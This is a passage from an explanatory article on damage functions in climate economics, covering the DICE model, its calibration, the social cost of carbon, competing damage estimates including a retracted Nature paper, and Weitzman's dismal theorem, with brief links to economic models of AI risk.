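# Damage functions in the economics of catastrophic AI risk

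## What is a damage function?

A damage function is an equation that turns the size of some driver, such as the rise in global temperature, into an economic loss. The best-known ones are part of integrated assessment models of climate change. An integrated assessment model links an economy to an outside process, such as the climate, so that each affects the other. In the climate case, the economy emits carbon, carbon warms the planet, and warming shrinks the economy. Governments have used these models to put a price on carbon emissions. More recently, economists have applied all or part of this method to advanced AI, where the driver is computing power, capability or adoption, and the loss may be as severe as human extinction. Economic models of AI use much of the same algebra as the climate models and draw many of the same criticisms, so the climate case comes first.

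The standard example is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which William Nordhaus first built around 1990. He won the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for this line of work. The review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) ranks DICE as the most popular model of its kind.

### The loop in DICE

DICE has one world economy, one good and time steps of five years. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, write out the equations of the 2023 version. Capital, labour and productivity first give gross output:

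Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here K is the capital stock, L the population and A a measure of productivity that grows along a preset path. The model then calculates emissions from output. At the start of the run, each $1,000 of output produces 0.291 tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide, and without new policy this ratio at first falls by 1.5% a year. Policy can cut emissions further by a share μ, which runs from 0 (no effort) to 1 (no net emissions). Climate equations track the emissions through the air and the oceans and give the resulting temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus tune these equations so that a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3°C.

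Temperature comes back into the economy through the damage function, Ω(T), which is the fraction of output that warming destroys. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, describes it as the equation that closes the loop. Cutting emissions costs output too, a fraction Λ that in 2020 equals 0.109 × μ^2.6. What remains for people to use is

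Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

Because the exponent is 2.6, each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. On these numbers, halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, and ending them about 11%. People consume part of Q and invest the rest, which adds to the capital stock for the next five-year period. A loss from warming in one period therefore also leaves a little less capital for later ones.

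The social planner chooses the remaining variable, μ. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets saving and emissions cuts in every period to maximize everyone's total welfare over several centuries. The planner has perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* points out, and so knows in advance what abatement will cost and how much damage each degree of warming will do. Spending more on abatement now lowers consumption now and raises it later. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), which presents the journal version of the model, reports that current policies lead to 3.6°C of warming in 2100 and an annual loss of 4.4% of output, compared with 2.6°C and 2.3% under the planner. The planner accepts that much warming because, on this curve, preventing the last few tenths of a degree costs more than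 it saves.

### The quadratic curve

The damage function itself is short:

D = aT²

D is the share of output lost, T is warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, and a is a single number. (The full DICE equation also has a term proportional to T, which Barrage and Nordhaus set to zero.) Economists call an equation's mathematical shape its functional form, which here is quadratic. Calibration means choosing the equation's numbers to match evidence or expert judgment.

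One point on the curve is enough to calibrate this function. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the loss at 3°C of warming at 3.12% of output, combining published studies, an estimate for climate tipping points and their own allowance for what the studies leave out. This gives a = 0.0312 / 3² = 0.00347, which determines the loss at every other level of warming, with the loss quadrupling when warming doubles.

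| Warming | Share of output lost | Extra loss for each further degree, at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.78% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 3°C | 3.12% | 2.1 percentage points |
| 4.5°C | 7.0% | 3.1 percentage points |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 4.2 percentage points |

The last column is the slope of the curve, 2aT. It doubles when the temperature doubles.

Barrage and Nordhaus put what they call a warning label on the equation because they calibrated it only for warming of 1 to 4°C. If the equation is extended beyond that range, losses do not reach 100% until about 17°C, a result nobody defends as realistic.

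### What one more tonne costs

Economists use the curve mainly to price emissions. The social cost of carbon is the money value of all the harm, present and future, that follows from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Formally it is a ratio:

SCC = − (change in welfare from one more tonne) / (change in welfare from one more dollar of consumption)

The minus sign makes the price of a harm positive. The slope converts a tonne's warming into lost output. Suppose a tonne emitted today permanently warms the planet by half a trillionth of a degree, and that in sixty years the world is 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and produces $400 trillion a year. The slope at 3°C is 2.08% of output per degree, or $8.3 trillion per degree, so the tonne reduces that year's output by a little over $4. The social cost of carbon is roughly the discounted sum of each year's loss.

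Discounting means giving a future amount less weight than the same amount today. At 4% a year, that $4 counts as about 40 cents. The rate has two main parts. One is impatience, which the 2023 working paper sets at 1% a year. The other comes from growth, because if people in sixty years are much richer, an extra dollar will mean less to them than it does to us. If consumption grows 2% a year and the value of an extra dollar falls about 1.5% for each 1% rise in consumption, the growth part is 1.5 × 2% = 3%, and the total is 4%.

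The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus find a social cost of carbon of $66 a tonne under current policies, for emissions in 2020. Under the planner's best policy, it is $32 with a constant discount rate of 5% and $485 with a rate of 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a separate model and finds a mean of $185, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413, at a near-term rate of 2%. At 2%, Barrage and Nordhaus's model, DICE, gives $176, so most of the gap between the two models' headline figures comes from the discount rate.

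The social cost of carbon also depends on the damage curve. When Barrage and Nordhaus raised the loss at 3°C from 3.12% to 9%, the social cost of carbon under the planner's best policy rose from $50 to $124. The functional form matters even if the loss at 3°C is fixed, because the social cost of carbon depends on the curve's slope rather than its height. If a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic all pass through 3.12% at 3°C, their slopes there are 1.0, 2.1 and 3.1 percentage points per degree. Experts who agree on the loss at 3°C could therefore disagree threefold about the added loss from slightly more warming.

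Once the planner has this price, the policy rule is to cut emissions in each period until avoiding the last tonne costs as much as the damage it would have done. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* describes this equality as the balance that DICE solves for in its standard form.

### What critics attack

The DICE curve is deterministic, meaning it gives a single loss for each temperature. Because the curve bends upward, calculating the loss at the expected temperature understates the expected loss. Suppose warming is equally likely to be 1.5°C or 4.5°C. The expected temperature is 3°C, which gives a loss of 3.12%, but the expected loss is the average of 0.78% and 7.0%, or 3.9%, which is a quarter higher. This example treats only the temperature as uncertain and keeps the coefficient a fixed.

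Some integrated assessment models avoid this limitation. The National Academies' *Damages Module*, a chapter of a 2017 report on the social cost of carbon, compares DICE with two other models, FUND (the Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) and PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect). FUND adds up losses across 14 sectors, including agriculture, cooling, storms and disease, instead of using a single curve for the whole economy. PAGE draws its parameters at random over many runs to produce a spread of losses, and FUND also allows for uncertain parameters. Researchers have also built versions of DICE that include randomness. Scheidegger summarises one of these, in which Friedl and colleagues found that beliefs about how strongly the climate responds to carbon accounted for 50–70% of the variation in the social cost of carbon, and the curvature of the damage function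 for another 15–25%.

A second complaint is that the curve is stationary, meaning that the relation between driver and loss is the same at every date. In DICE, 3°C of warming costs 3.12% of output in both 2080 and 2180, whether the world took fifty years to warm that far or two hundred. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the equation leaves out the speed of warming and captures its duration only indirectly. FUND drops part of this assumption by making people less vulnerable to climate-related disease as they grow richer. In a 2017 review by Diaz and Moore, which Rising (2024) reproduces in *Current Understanding of Economic Consequences of Climate Change*, warming of 4°C costs about 4% of GDP in DICE and PAGE and about 1% in FUND. When Diaz and Moore gave all three models the same assumption about income and vulnerability, the spread shrank by roughly a factor of three. Most of the disagreement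 was therefore about how well future people will cope, which temperature data can do little to settle.

Condon, a law professor at Boston University, argues in *Damage Functions (Or Why I Am Mad at Economists)* that a "gently upward-swooping line" cannot describe a world with breaking points. Past some temperature, for example, crops die rather than yield a bit less. She also objects to using a single global average temperature as the driver, since it is a poor guide to a flood in one city or a drought in another. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that, apart from the allowance for tipping points, their quadratic has no thresholds. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a steeper form, in which one term is the ratio of temperature to a threshold, raised to the power 6.754. That term adds little below the threshold, but at the threshold the loss is at least half of output. PAGE instead adds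 a sudden extra loss that becomes possible above 3°C. Modelers chose both shapes in advance, and there are no observations of a world 5°C warmer with which to choose between them.

Finally, DICE counts the loss as a share of that year's output. In the 2023 working paper, world output under current policies grows from about $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, or a little over 2% a year on average. The loss from warming in 2100 is 5.0%, which is equivalent to between two and three years of growth, so the people of 2100 are still far richer than we are. Productivity keeps growing along its preset path regardless of the damage. A catastrophe that destroyed institutions, stopped research, or killed a large part of the population would fit into the equation only as an implausibly large percentage.

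Barrage and Nordhaus respond to complaints about oversimplification by saying that a model is not meant to replicate the world, and that a small model can show the trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly than a large one. This defence seems fair for moderate warming but is weaker for questions about collapse, because the simplifications remove what one wants to study.

### Risk, death and extreme losses

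Once losses become uncertain or very large, economists need a few more tools, and the AI literature uses all of them.

Risk aversion, written η, is how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. Suppose a gamble gives equal chances of consuming 50 or 150, for an average of 100. Someone with η = 1.5 would accept a guaranteed 80 instead, and someone with η = 3 would accept 67, because a higher η puts more weight on the bad outcome. Many models use the same number for the growth part of the discount rate, which treats dislike of risk and dislike of inequality between generations as the same thing. Barrage and Nordhaus state that the number they use for the growth part in DICE does not represent risk aversion, and more elaborate models have a separate parameter for each attitude.

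Deaths must be given a money value before they can be included in a total in dollars. *The mortality cost of carbon* explains that one can count the extra deaths from a tonne of carbon without such a value, but the social cost of carbon requires one. The usual choice is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $100 / 0.00001 = $10 million. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. This value is based on small risks to individuals, and it is not obvious that it means anything when everybody is at risk at once.

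A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up over a century. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe for that long is about 90% at a rate of 0.1% a year and about 37% at 1% a year.

A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average. Under a bell curve, they become rare quickly. About 1 outcome in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, and only about 1 in 32,000 lies more than four above it. Suppose instead that a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion then add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. Each higher tenfold band adds the same amount again, so the average is infinite unless something caps the losses.

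### Damage functions and hazard functions

A damage function gives how much the world loses at each level of the driver, while a hazard function gives the hazard rate, or how likely the loss is, at each level. The two are easy to confuse because "3% at this level" could describe either. Many economic models of AI use a hazard function where DICE uses a damage function.

Risks with the same average loss can reduce welfare by different amounts. A 3.47% chance of losing nine-tenths of consumption has the same average loss as a certain loss of 3.12%, but for a planner with η = 1.5 it is as bad as a certain loss of 13.5%. A modeller who put the average loss into a damage function would therefore understate the harm by a factor of more than four.

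A hazard rate also differs from the DICE damage function in how losses depend on time. In DICE, the loss in any year depends on that year's temperature, so damage would shrink if the planet cooled. A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in each year, given that none has happened yet, and lowering the driver after a catastrophe does not reverse the loss. For a planner who expects nothing of value after the catastrophe, a hazard of 1% a year has nearly the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate, because each year is 1% less likely to be reached than the year before.

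A model can contain both functions, one for the chance of a catastrophe and one for its size. Economists who want to include human extinction also have to decide separately what value to give it. With η above 1, the standard welfare formula falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of zero consumption would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

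## Where do the numbers in a climate damage function come from?

The coefficient in DICE comes from one number, a 3.12% loss of world output at 3°C of warming, which Barrage and Nordhaus calculate by adding three parts.

| Part | Loss at 3°C | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published damage studies | 1.62% | A synthesis of the literature, up from 1.22% in the previous version |
| Tipping points | 1.00% | One study, by Dietz and colleagues in 2021 |
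| Everything else | 0.50% | The modellers' own judgment |

Only the first part draws on the general literature on climate damage, and it makes up just over half of the total. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that the studies behind it generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. The half-point they add by judgment therefore has to cover all of these, along with uncertainty and any research too new for the synthesis. Their run with a 9% loss at 3°C implies about $12.60 a tonne for each percentage point of loss, so the half-point accounts for roughly $6 of the planner's $50 carbon price.

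A tipping point is a level of warming at which a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, starts to change into a different state. All three parts of the damage estimate go into a single quadratic coefficient, so the loss from tipping points rises as smoothly as the rest, from 0.25% of output at 1.5°C to 1% at 3°C and 4% at 6°C.

Economists estimate climate losses in three main ways. They add up losses sector by sector, pool published estimates, or fit past economic growth to past weather and project the relationship forward.

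### Adding up losses by sector

*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) traces the first method to a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus sorted the US economy by its sensitivity to warming. He classed 3% of output as highly sensitive, such as farming, 10% as moderately sensitive, and 87% as barely affected, including manufacturing, finance, trade and government. The losses he could quantify came to about 0.25% of national income at 3°C of warming. He raised this to around 1% to account for what he had left out, called the adjustment "purely ad hoc", and said his hunch was that the total would not exceed 2%. By Keen and colleagues' count, 11 of the 18 damage studies in the 2014 report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, used the same method.

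A recent example shows how the adding up works. De Bruin, Everett and Cassidy (2026), in *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models*, estimate losses in 15 world regions from six causes, which are coastal flooding, river flooding, illness and death, energy use, labour productivity and tourism. Each cause needs its own method. For the coast, they use a model that splits the world's shoreline into about 12,000 segments and finds the cheapest way to protect or abandon each one. For health, they take the years of life that people in each region lost to diseases such as malaria in 2015 and scale them by the World Health Organization's projections of extra deaths from climate change. For tourism, they fit tourist arrivals to temperature, coastline, land area and income, and then raise the temperature. Finally, they express every loss as a share of the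 region's GDP, plot the shares against warming, and fit this equation to the points:

Loss = α₁ × T^α₂ + α₃ × T^α₄

Results vary widely by region. With high emissions, coastal flooding alone costs Africa 13% of GDP in 2100 and Canada nothing. The results also depend on how fast each economy grows. With moderate emissions, coastal damage in the region covering most of the poorer Asian countries falls from 6.8% of GDP in 2050 to 2.9% in 2100. The sea keeps rising and the dollar damage grows, but GDP grows faster. A curve that relates the loss to temperature alone cannot represent this effect of economic growth.

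The main weakness of adding up is that anything the researcher does not list counts as zero. De Bruin and colleagues, for instance, did not include farming among their six categories, although they counted deaths from undernutrition under health. They also did not formally analyze uncertainty, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

Keen and colleagues criticize the older studies for a related reason. They argue that Nordhaus confused climate with weather when he arrived at his 87%, because the "unaffected" sectors have nothing in common except that people work indoors or underground. They add that fires and floods destroy factories and offices as well as crops. Some places may become too hot to live in, which would leave their factories without workers. Manufacturing also needs energy, food and minerals from elsewhere. These objections seem right, and later work supports part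 of them. De Bruin and colleagues find that extremely hot days reduce working hours even in low-risk sectors, and their global damage curve is steeper than those Nordhaus and the economist Richard Tol published between 2009 and 2014. Better data have therefore raised this method's damage estimates, but they remain far below the losses that Keen and colleagues have in mind.

Some researchers feed the sector losses into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates many linked markets whose prices adjust until supply meets demand. This usually lowers the total, because people in the model switch away from whatever has become scarce. Keen and colleagues consider this another reason the estimates are too low. The adjustment is realistic for gradual changes but harder to defend if several major harvests fail in the same few years.

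### Pooling published estimates

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. In the simplest kind, a researcher collects estimates from the literature, each pairing an amount of warming with a loss, and fits a curve through them.

The studies overlap, so averaging them can count the same calculation more than once. Suppose four papers report losses of 2%, 2%, 2% and 10%, and the first three are versions of the same calculation. The plain average is 4%, but counting the repeated calculation only once raises it to 6%. Howard and Sterner corrected for this kind of duplication in their 2017 paper, *Few and not so far between*. When they put their preferred curve into the 2013 version of DICE, the social cost of carbon was three to four times as high, and four to five times as high once they included catastrophes. They also found that the size of the bias depended heavily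 on how they treated speculative estimates for warming above 4°C.

For the alternative damage curve in DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus use damage of 9% at 3°C, which they consider a reasonable middle value from Howard and Sterner's preferred estimates, though they have reservations about the sample and procedures. The main curve is based on a competing meta-analysis by Nordhaus and Moffat, also from 2017. *Between Two Worlds* (2022) points out that Nordhaus used both meta-analyses in his Nobel paper to illustrate how uncertain climate damages are, even though researchers had long regarded meta-analysis as the objective way to reach a consensus. In *Methodology Matters* (2025), Howard and Sterner note that pooled estimates of global damage still cover a wide range.

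Much of the disagreement comes from choices that researchers make before any calculation. Nordhaus and Moffat give less weight to older studies, republished estimates and methods they consider uninformative. In *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, Tol uses more estimates than Howard and Sterner did but omits some of theirs. He also analyses studies of climate separately from studies of weather. His central estimate of the effect of warming is negative throughout, with a wide margin of error that is skewed towards worse outcomes.

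Pooling also cannot correct an omission that all the studies share. If none of them includes the cost of social unrest, the average will omit it too. Tol himself wrote in 2009, in a passage that Keen and colleagues quote, that the researchers in this field know each other well, use similar data and may be subject to group-think.

One can also estimate a probability distribution instead of a single curve. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) uses published studies to estimate a joint distribution for temperature and its effect on GDP, because lawmakers had asked about the range of possible outcomes. This reflects disagreement between studies better than a single curve does, but it still depends on the same studies.

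### Fitting growth to the weather

The earliest statistical studies compared hot places with cold ones. They fitted a curve to today's incomes and temperatures and used it to predict what warming would do. When Keen and colleagues fitted such a curve to US states, temperature explained only about 10% of the variation in output per person.

Alaska and Maryland illustrate a deeper problem with the fit. They have very different climates but similar incomes, and Tol inferred from such comparisons that climate is not a primary driver of income. Keen and colleagues reply that both states can be rich because they trade with places such as Iowa, which grows grain, while a warming planet has nobody outside it to trade with. The comparison shows that people can prosper in many climates once they have built for them, but it is much weaker evidence about a climate that is changing everywhere at once.

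Newer studies compare each country's economic growth in hotter years with its growth in cooler years. Using data for 1960 to 2010, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) found that growth rises with temperature up to an annual average of about 13°C and falls beyond it. Projecting this forward, they estimated that unmitigated warming would reduce average world income by about 23% by 2100. The projection assumes that future economies will respond to heat as today's do. Burke and his co-authors defended this assumption on the grounds that they saw little sign of adaptation in fifty years of data. Kahn and colleagues used a similar approach on data for 1960 to 2014 and estimated a loss of about 7% by 2100.

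In a 2024 working paper, Bilal and Känzig used global temperature instead of each country's own, arguing that it is a better guide to storms, heatwaves and other extremes, which local averages can miss. They estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by about 12%, which implies a social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne. On the DICE curve, warming from 1.5°C to 2.5°C lowers output by 1.4%. Their method's weakness is that it relies on a single global series, covering a few decades and containing few large temperature swings. Anything else that affected the world economy in those years can distort the result.

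### Lower output or slower growth?

A large part of the gap between these studies and DICE depends on what warming is supposed to damage. In DICE, it takes a share of each year's output. If warming slows growth instead, each year starts from the reduced output of the year before:

Output this year = output last year × (1 + g − d)

Here g is normal growth and d is the amount warming subtracts from it, so the losses accumulate. The table compares a loss of 1% of output with a loss of one percentage point of growth, assuming that normal growth is 2% a year and that the planet warms once and stays at the new temperature.

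| Years since the warming | Loss if output is 1% lower | Loss if growth is 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 80 | 1% | 55% |

The two versions look the same in the first year. An economist can tell them apart only by checking whether output rebounds after a hot year, which is difficult because recessions, wars and oil prices also affect output.

There are good reasons to expect some lasting harm. A flood that destroys a factory reduces output until someone rebuilds it, and a government that spends money on sea walls has less to spend on research. DICE captures such effects only weakly, through lower investment. In 2015 Dietz and Stern changed the model so that warming could also damage the capital stock or productivity. Combined with a steeper damage curve and more uncertainty about the climate, this made the optimal emissions cuts much faster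 than in standard DICE.

Tol objects to one version of the growth argument. Some regressions make the growth rate depend on the level of temperature, so even after warming stopped, output would keep falling further behind what it would have been without warming, forever. He considers this inconsistent with the climate literature, and finds that some studies of this type estimate a positive effect and others a negative one. He accepts in principle the regressions in which growth depends on the change in temperature. In these, growth recovers once the temperature settles, so output stays permanently lower but stops falling further behind. On this view, the 1% that appears in row after row of the table is closer to the truth than the 55%, though 1% could be too low.

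### The paper that Nature retracted

The most prominent recent estimate came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. Their model used data on more than 1,600 regions and allowed weather to affect growth for several years. They concluded that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% income loss by mid-century (likely range 11–29%), compared with a world without further climate change.

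The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, quickly adopted the result in its climate scenarios, which banks and regulators use to test how well lenders would survive. According to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, the new study led the NGFS to raise its projected loss at 3°C of warming at the end of the century from 7–14% to around 30%.

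In August 2025, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang published a critique in *Nature*. Hsiang had co-written the 23% estimate of 2015, so the critique did not come from people who expected climate damage to be small. The three found that the data for Uzbekistan were wrong and strongly influenced the global result. *Too Big to Fail*, a newsletter article by Pielke, a critic of the study, reports that correcting the data cut the projected loss in 2100 by about two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. This means the data could not rule out zero loss, not that they showed the loss to be zero.

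The same day, Kotz and his co-authors released a revised analysis, announced in PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025). The revision put the mid-century loss at 17%, with a wider range of 6–31%. *Nature* retracted the original paper in December 2025. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* attributes the retraction to errors in the underlying data and notes that the original projections were outliers.

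The episode removed the published basis for a number that central banks already had in their scenarios. As a rough illustration, cutting the NGFS's 30% by two-thirds would leave 10%, which is inside the old range. Supervisors who used the scenarios could have told banks to prepare for a threefold increase in projected damage, mainly because of one paper.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field and the NGFS by arguing that open data and public corrections are how good science works, and that proprietary climate-risk models rarely allow such checking. This is a fair defence of the research, but it is less convincing as a defence of the decision to give one new study so much influence over a financial stress test before other economists had checked it.

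The main estimates now look like this. They cover different dates and amounts of warming, so one cannot rank them exactly.

| Estimate | Method | Loss of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | Synthesis of studies, plus tipping points and judgment | 3.12% at 3°C |
| Kahn and colleagues | Growth and weather within countries | About 7% by 2100 |
| Howard and Sterner | Pooling, corrected for duplicates | About 9% at 3°C |
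| Kotz and colleagues, revised | Growth and weather within regions | 17% by mid-century |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | Growth and weather within countries | About 23% by 2100 |
| Bilal and Känzig | World output and global temperature | About 12% for each 1°C |

### What the choice of curve decides

Even if everyone agreed on the loss at 3°C, they would still need a functional form to reach higher temperatures. The steeper curve that Weitzman proposed in 2012 makes a useful comparison with DICE:

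D = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The squared term behaves much like the DICE quadratic. The last term is negligible at 1.5°C, but it overtakes the squared term at about 3.7°C and is more than four times as large by 5°C. Weitzman chose the numbers so that the loss would be 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C.

| Warming | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
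| 4°C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% |

At 1.5°C, which is close to today's warming, the curves differ by about a quarter of a percentage point of output. World growth varies more than that from year to year, so no plausible amount of economic data from the present climate could show which curve is right. The curves almost meet at 3°C, but at 6°C the loss on one is four times the loss on the other.

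The curves imply different carbon prices well before 6°C, because the price depends on the slope. At 3°C, the loss rises by 2.1 percentage points per degree on the DICE curve and 3.1 on Weitzman's. The harm from an extra tonne at that temperature is therefore about 50% greater on his curve, although the total loss is slightly smaller.

The choice of curve matters even more when high warming is possible but not certain. With a 90% chance of 3°C and a 10% chance of 6°C, the expected loss is 4.1% on the DICE curve and 7.6% on Weitzman's. Most of Weitzman's figure comes from the unlikely 6°C outcome. His better-known theorem on extreme losses also depends on outcomes of this kind.

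*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE-2023. In its high-growth case, AI transforms the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and with weak climate policy the planet warms by 4.2°C by 2100, just outside the 1–4°C range for which Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the DICE damage equation. At 4.2°C, the DICE curve gives a 6.1% loss of output and Weitzman's gives 11%, before accounting for any help AI provides with adaptation.

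### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that the damage functions in these models are essentially made up. In his view, neither theory nor data supports their shapes or numbers, and the models give policymakers a false sense of precision. He would rather ask experts directly about catastrophic outcomes. Theory indeed gives no reason for losses to rise with the square of temperature instead of its seventh power. Climate Interactive's *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023) describes a policy simulator that makes this choice explicit by having users pick a published damage curve from a menu or design their own.

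Barrage and Nordhaus accept much of this criticism. They call damages "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics" and agree that reliable long-run estimates have proven extremely difficult. But they reply that nobody can weigh the cost of cutting emissions without some estimate of the harm. A government that chooses a carbon price without a damage function is still making an unwritten guess about damage. They add that warming stays between 1 and 4°C in their scenarios for the first hundred years, so the equation is mostly used where there is some evidence. "Made up" is too strong for that range, although the evidence still allows a threefold disagreement at 3°C. Pindyck is right that the curve is a guess above 4°C.

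Keen and colleagues argue that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse however high the damage. They also accuse Nordhaus of misreporting a 2008 survey of tipping points by Timothy Lenton, later one of Keen's co-authors, and others. Nordhaus had justified his smooth curve by saying the survey found no critical tipping point with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C. But Lenton and his co-authors warned that Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet could tip with 0.5 to 2°C of warming, and that at least five other systems might surprise us by tipping this century. The 300 years was how long the Greenland ice would take to melt after tipping. Keen and colleagues allow that Nordhaus may have relied on a later table by Lenton, but it ranked the impacts only against each other.

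Keen and colleagues also complain that nearly every revision of DICE since the early 1990s had reduced the predicted damage. Their list of Nordhaus's equations implies a loss at 3°C of about 4.3% in 1999, 2.5% in 2008 and 2% in 2018. DICE-2023 raised the loss to 3.12%, a third of which comes from a new allowance for tipping points. This answers the criticism that the model ignores tipping points, but the size of their effect is still disputed. Keen and colleagues cite work in which putting experts' probabilities for tipping points into DICE raised the social cost of carbon more than eightfold.

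The newest challenge is *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a report published in February 2026 by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker. It draws on a survey of 68 climate scientists in 12 countries, who agreed strongly that current damage functions understate the risk. According to the University of Exeter's summary, losses come mostly from local extremes that barely affect the global average temperature, shocks spread from one sector to another, and GDP can even rise after a disaster because of spending on rebuilding. Altiorem's summary of the report gives the scientists' estimates of losses as 43–88% at 3–4°C of warming in one place and 44–88% at 3°C alone in another. The low end of each range is more than ten times the DICE figure for 3°C.

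It is unclear how much weight these numbers deserve. Climate scientists know far more than economists about which physical changes are likely, but the loss of GDP also depends on how people, firms and governments respond, which is outside climate scientists' expertise. Keen and colleagues made the reverse objection to a survey that Nordhaus published in 1994. He asked 19 people, including himself, how warming would affect the economy, and most were economists. The average answer for 3°C by 2090 was a loss of 3.6%. The three natural scientists expected losses about thirty times as large as those expected by economists from outside environmental economics, and one climate scientist refused to answer. The two professions have therefore disagreed for three decades, and surveying more people from only one of them will not resolve this.

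The Regulatory Review article disputes the idea that economists are complacent, citing a survey of hundreds of economists in which most expected large damages and thought inaction would cost significantly more than action. The survey weakens the charge against the profession as a whole, but it does not support any particular damage curve. Carbon Tracker recommends that modellers publish ranges, state their assumptions and say where their models may fail, instead of giving a single best estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus already do some of this with their 1–4°C warning and their alternative curve, which is steeper but still quadratic.

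## What happens when the worst losses cannot be ruled out?

On Weitzman's steep curve, most of the expected loss came from an unlikely 6°C of warming. He also considered a harder case, in which a larger loss is always possible. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) showed that cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected costs with its expected benefits, can fail to give usable answers in this case. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

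The theorem concerns how much people today would give up for a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. The unit is worth little if the people who receive it are rich and a great deal if they are starving. Its expected value is the average over all such cases, weighted by their probability. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the unit's value rises faster than the probability falls as outcomes get worse, so the average is infinite.

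### A simple version

Let s be the fraction of today's consumption that survives, and suppose the chance that less than x survives is

Pr(s < x) = x^k

for x between 0 and 1. A lower k means a fatter tail. The chance of losing more than 90% of consumption is 0.1% when k is 3 and 1% when k is 2.

For someone with risk aversion η, an extra unit is worth s^(−η) times its normal value. With η = 2, it is worth four times as much after consumption has halved and 100 times as much after consumption has fallen by 90%. To get the expected value, multiply s^(−η) by the probability density, k × s^(k−1), and add up over all values of s from 0 to 1:

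Expected value = k / (k − η) if k is greater than η, and infinite otherwise

The table uses η = 2. Its third and fourth columns rule out outcomes in which less than a certain fraction of consumption survives.

| k | Chance of losing more than 90% | At least 1/1,000 survives | At least 1/1,000,000 survives | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
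| 2.5 | 0.3% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2.1 | 0.8% | 10.5 | 15.7 | 21 |
| 2 | 1% | 13.8 | 27.6 | Infinite |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Infinite |

When k is 3 or more, ignoring losses above 99.9% barely changes the answer. When k is 1, the answer is one divided by the minimum, which nobody can measure. If average consumption is $10,000 a year, a thousandth of it is $10 a year, which nobody could live on. The bottom of the range therefore represents death, and choosing a minimum means deciding how bad it would be for everyone to die.

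Setting k to 1 makes every surviving fraction equally likely, which is far too pessimistic for a forecast. But even with a 1% chance of such a catastrophe and a 99% chance of no loss, the expected value is about 11 if the minimum surviving fraction is a thousandth and about 10,000 if it is a millionth.

The rows for k = 2.1 and k = 2 show that an infinite average is not always alarming. The average is finite for k = 2.1 and infinite for k = 2, but the chance of losing more than 90% is almost the same in both rows, and so is the average if at least a thousandth survives. How fast the average grows as the minimum surviving share falls is a better guide to how much the extremes matter.

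### Learning about the tail from few observations

The simple version assumes a fat tail from the start. Weitzman's main contribution was to derive one from ordinary statistical reasoning.

His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption growth between them, net of climate damage, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If people know the curve's width, the expected value of a sure unit of future consumption is finite. With η = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, uncertainty multiplies that value by only 1.65.

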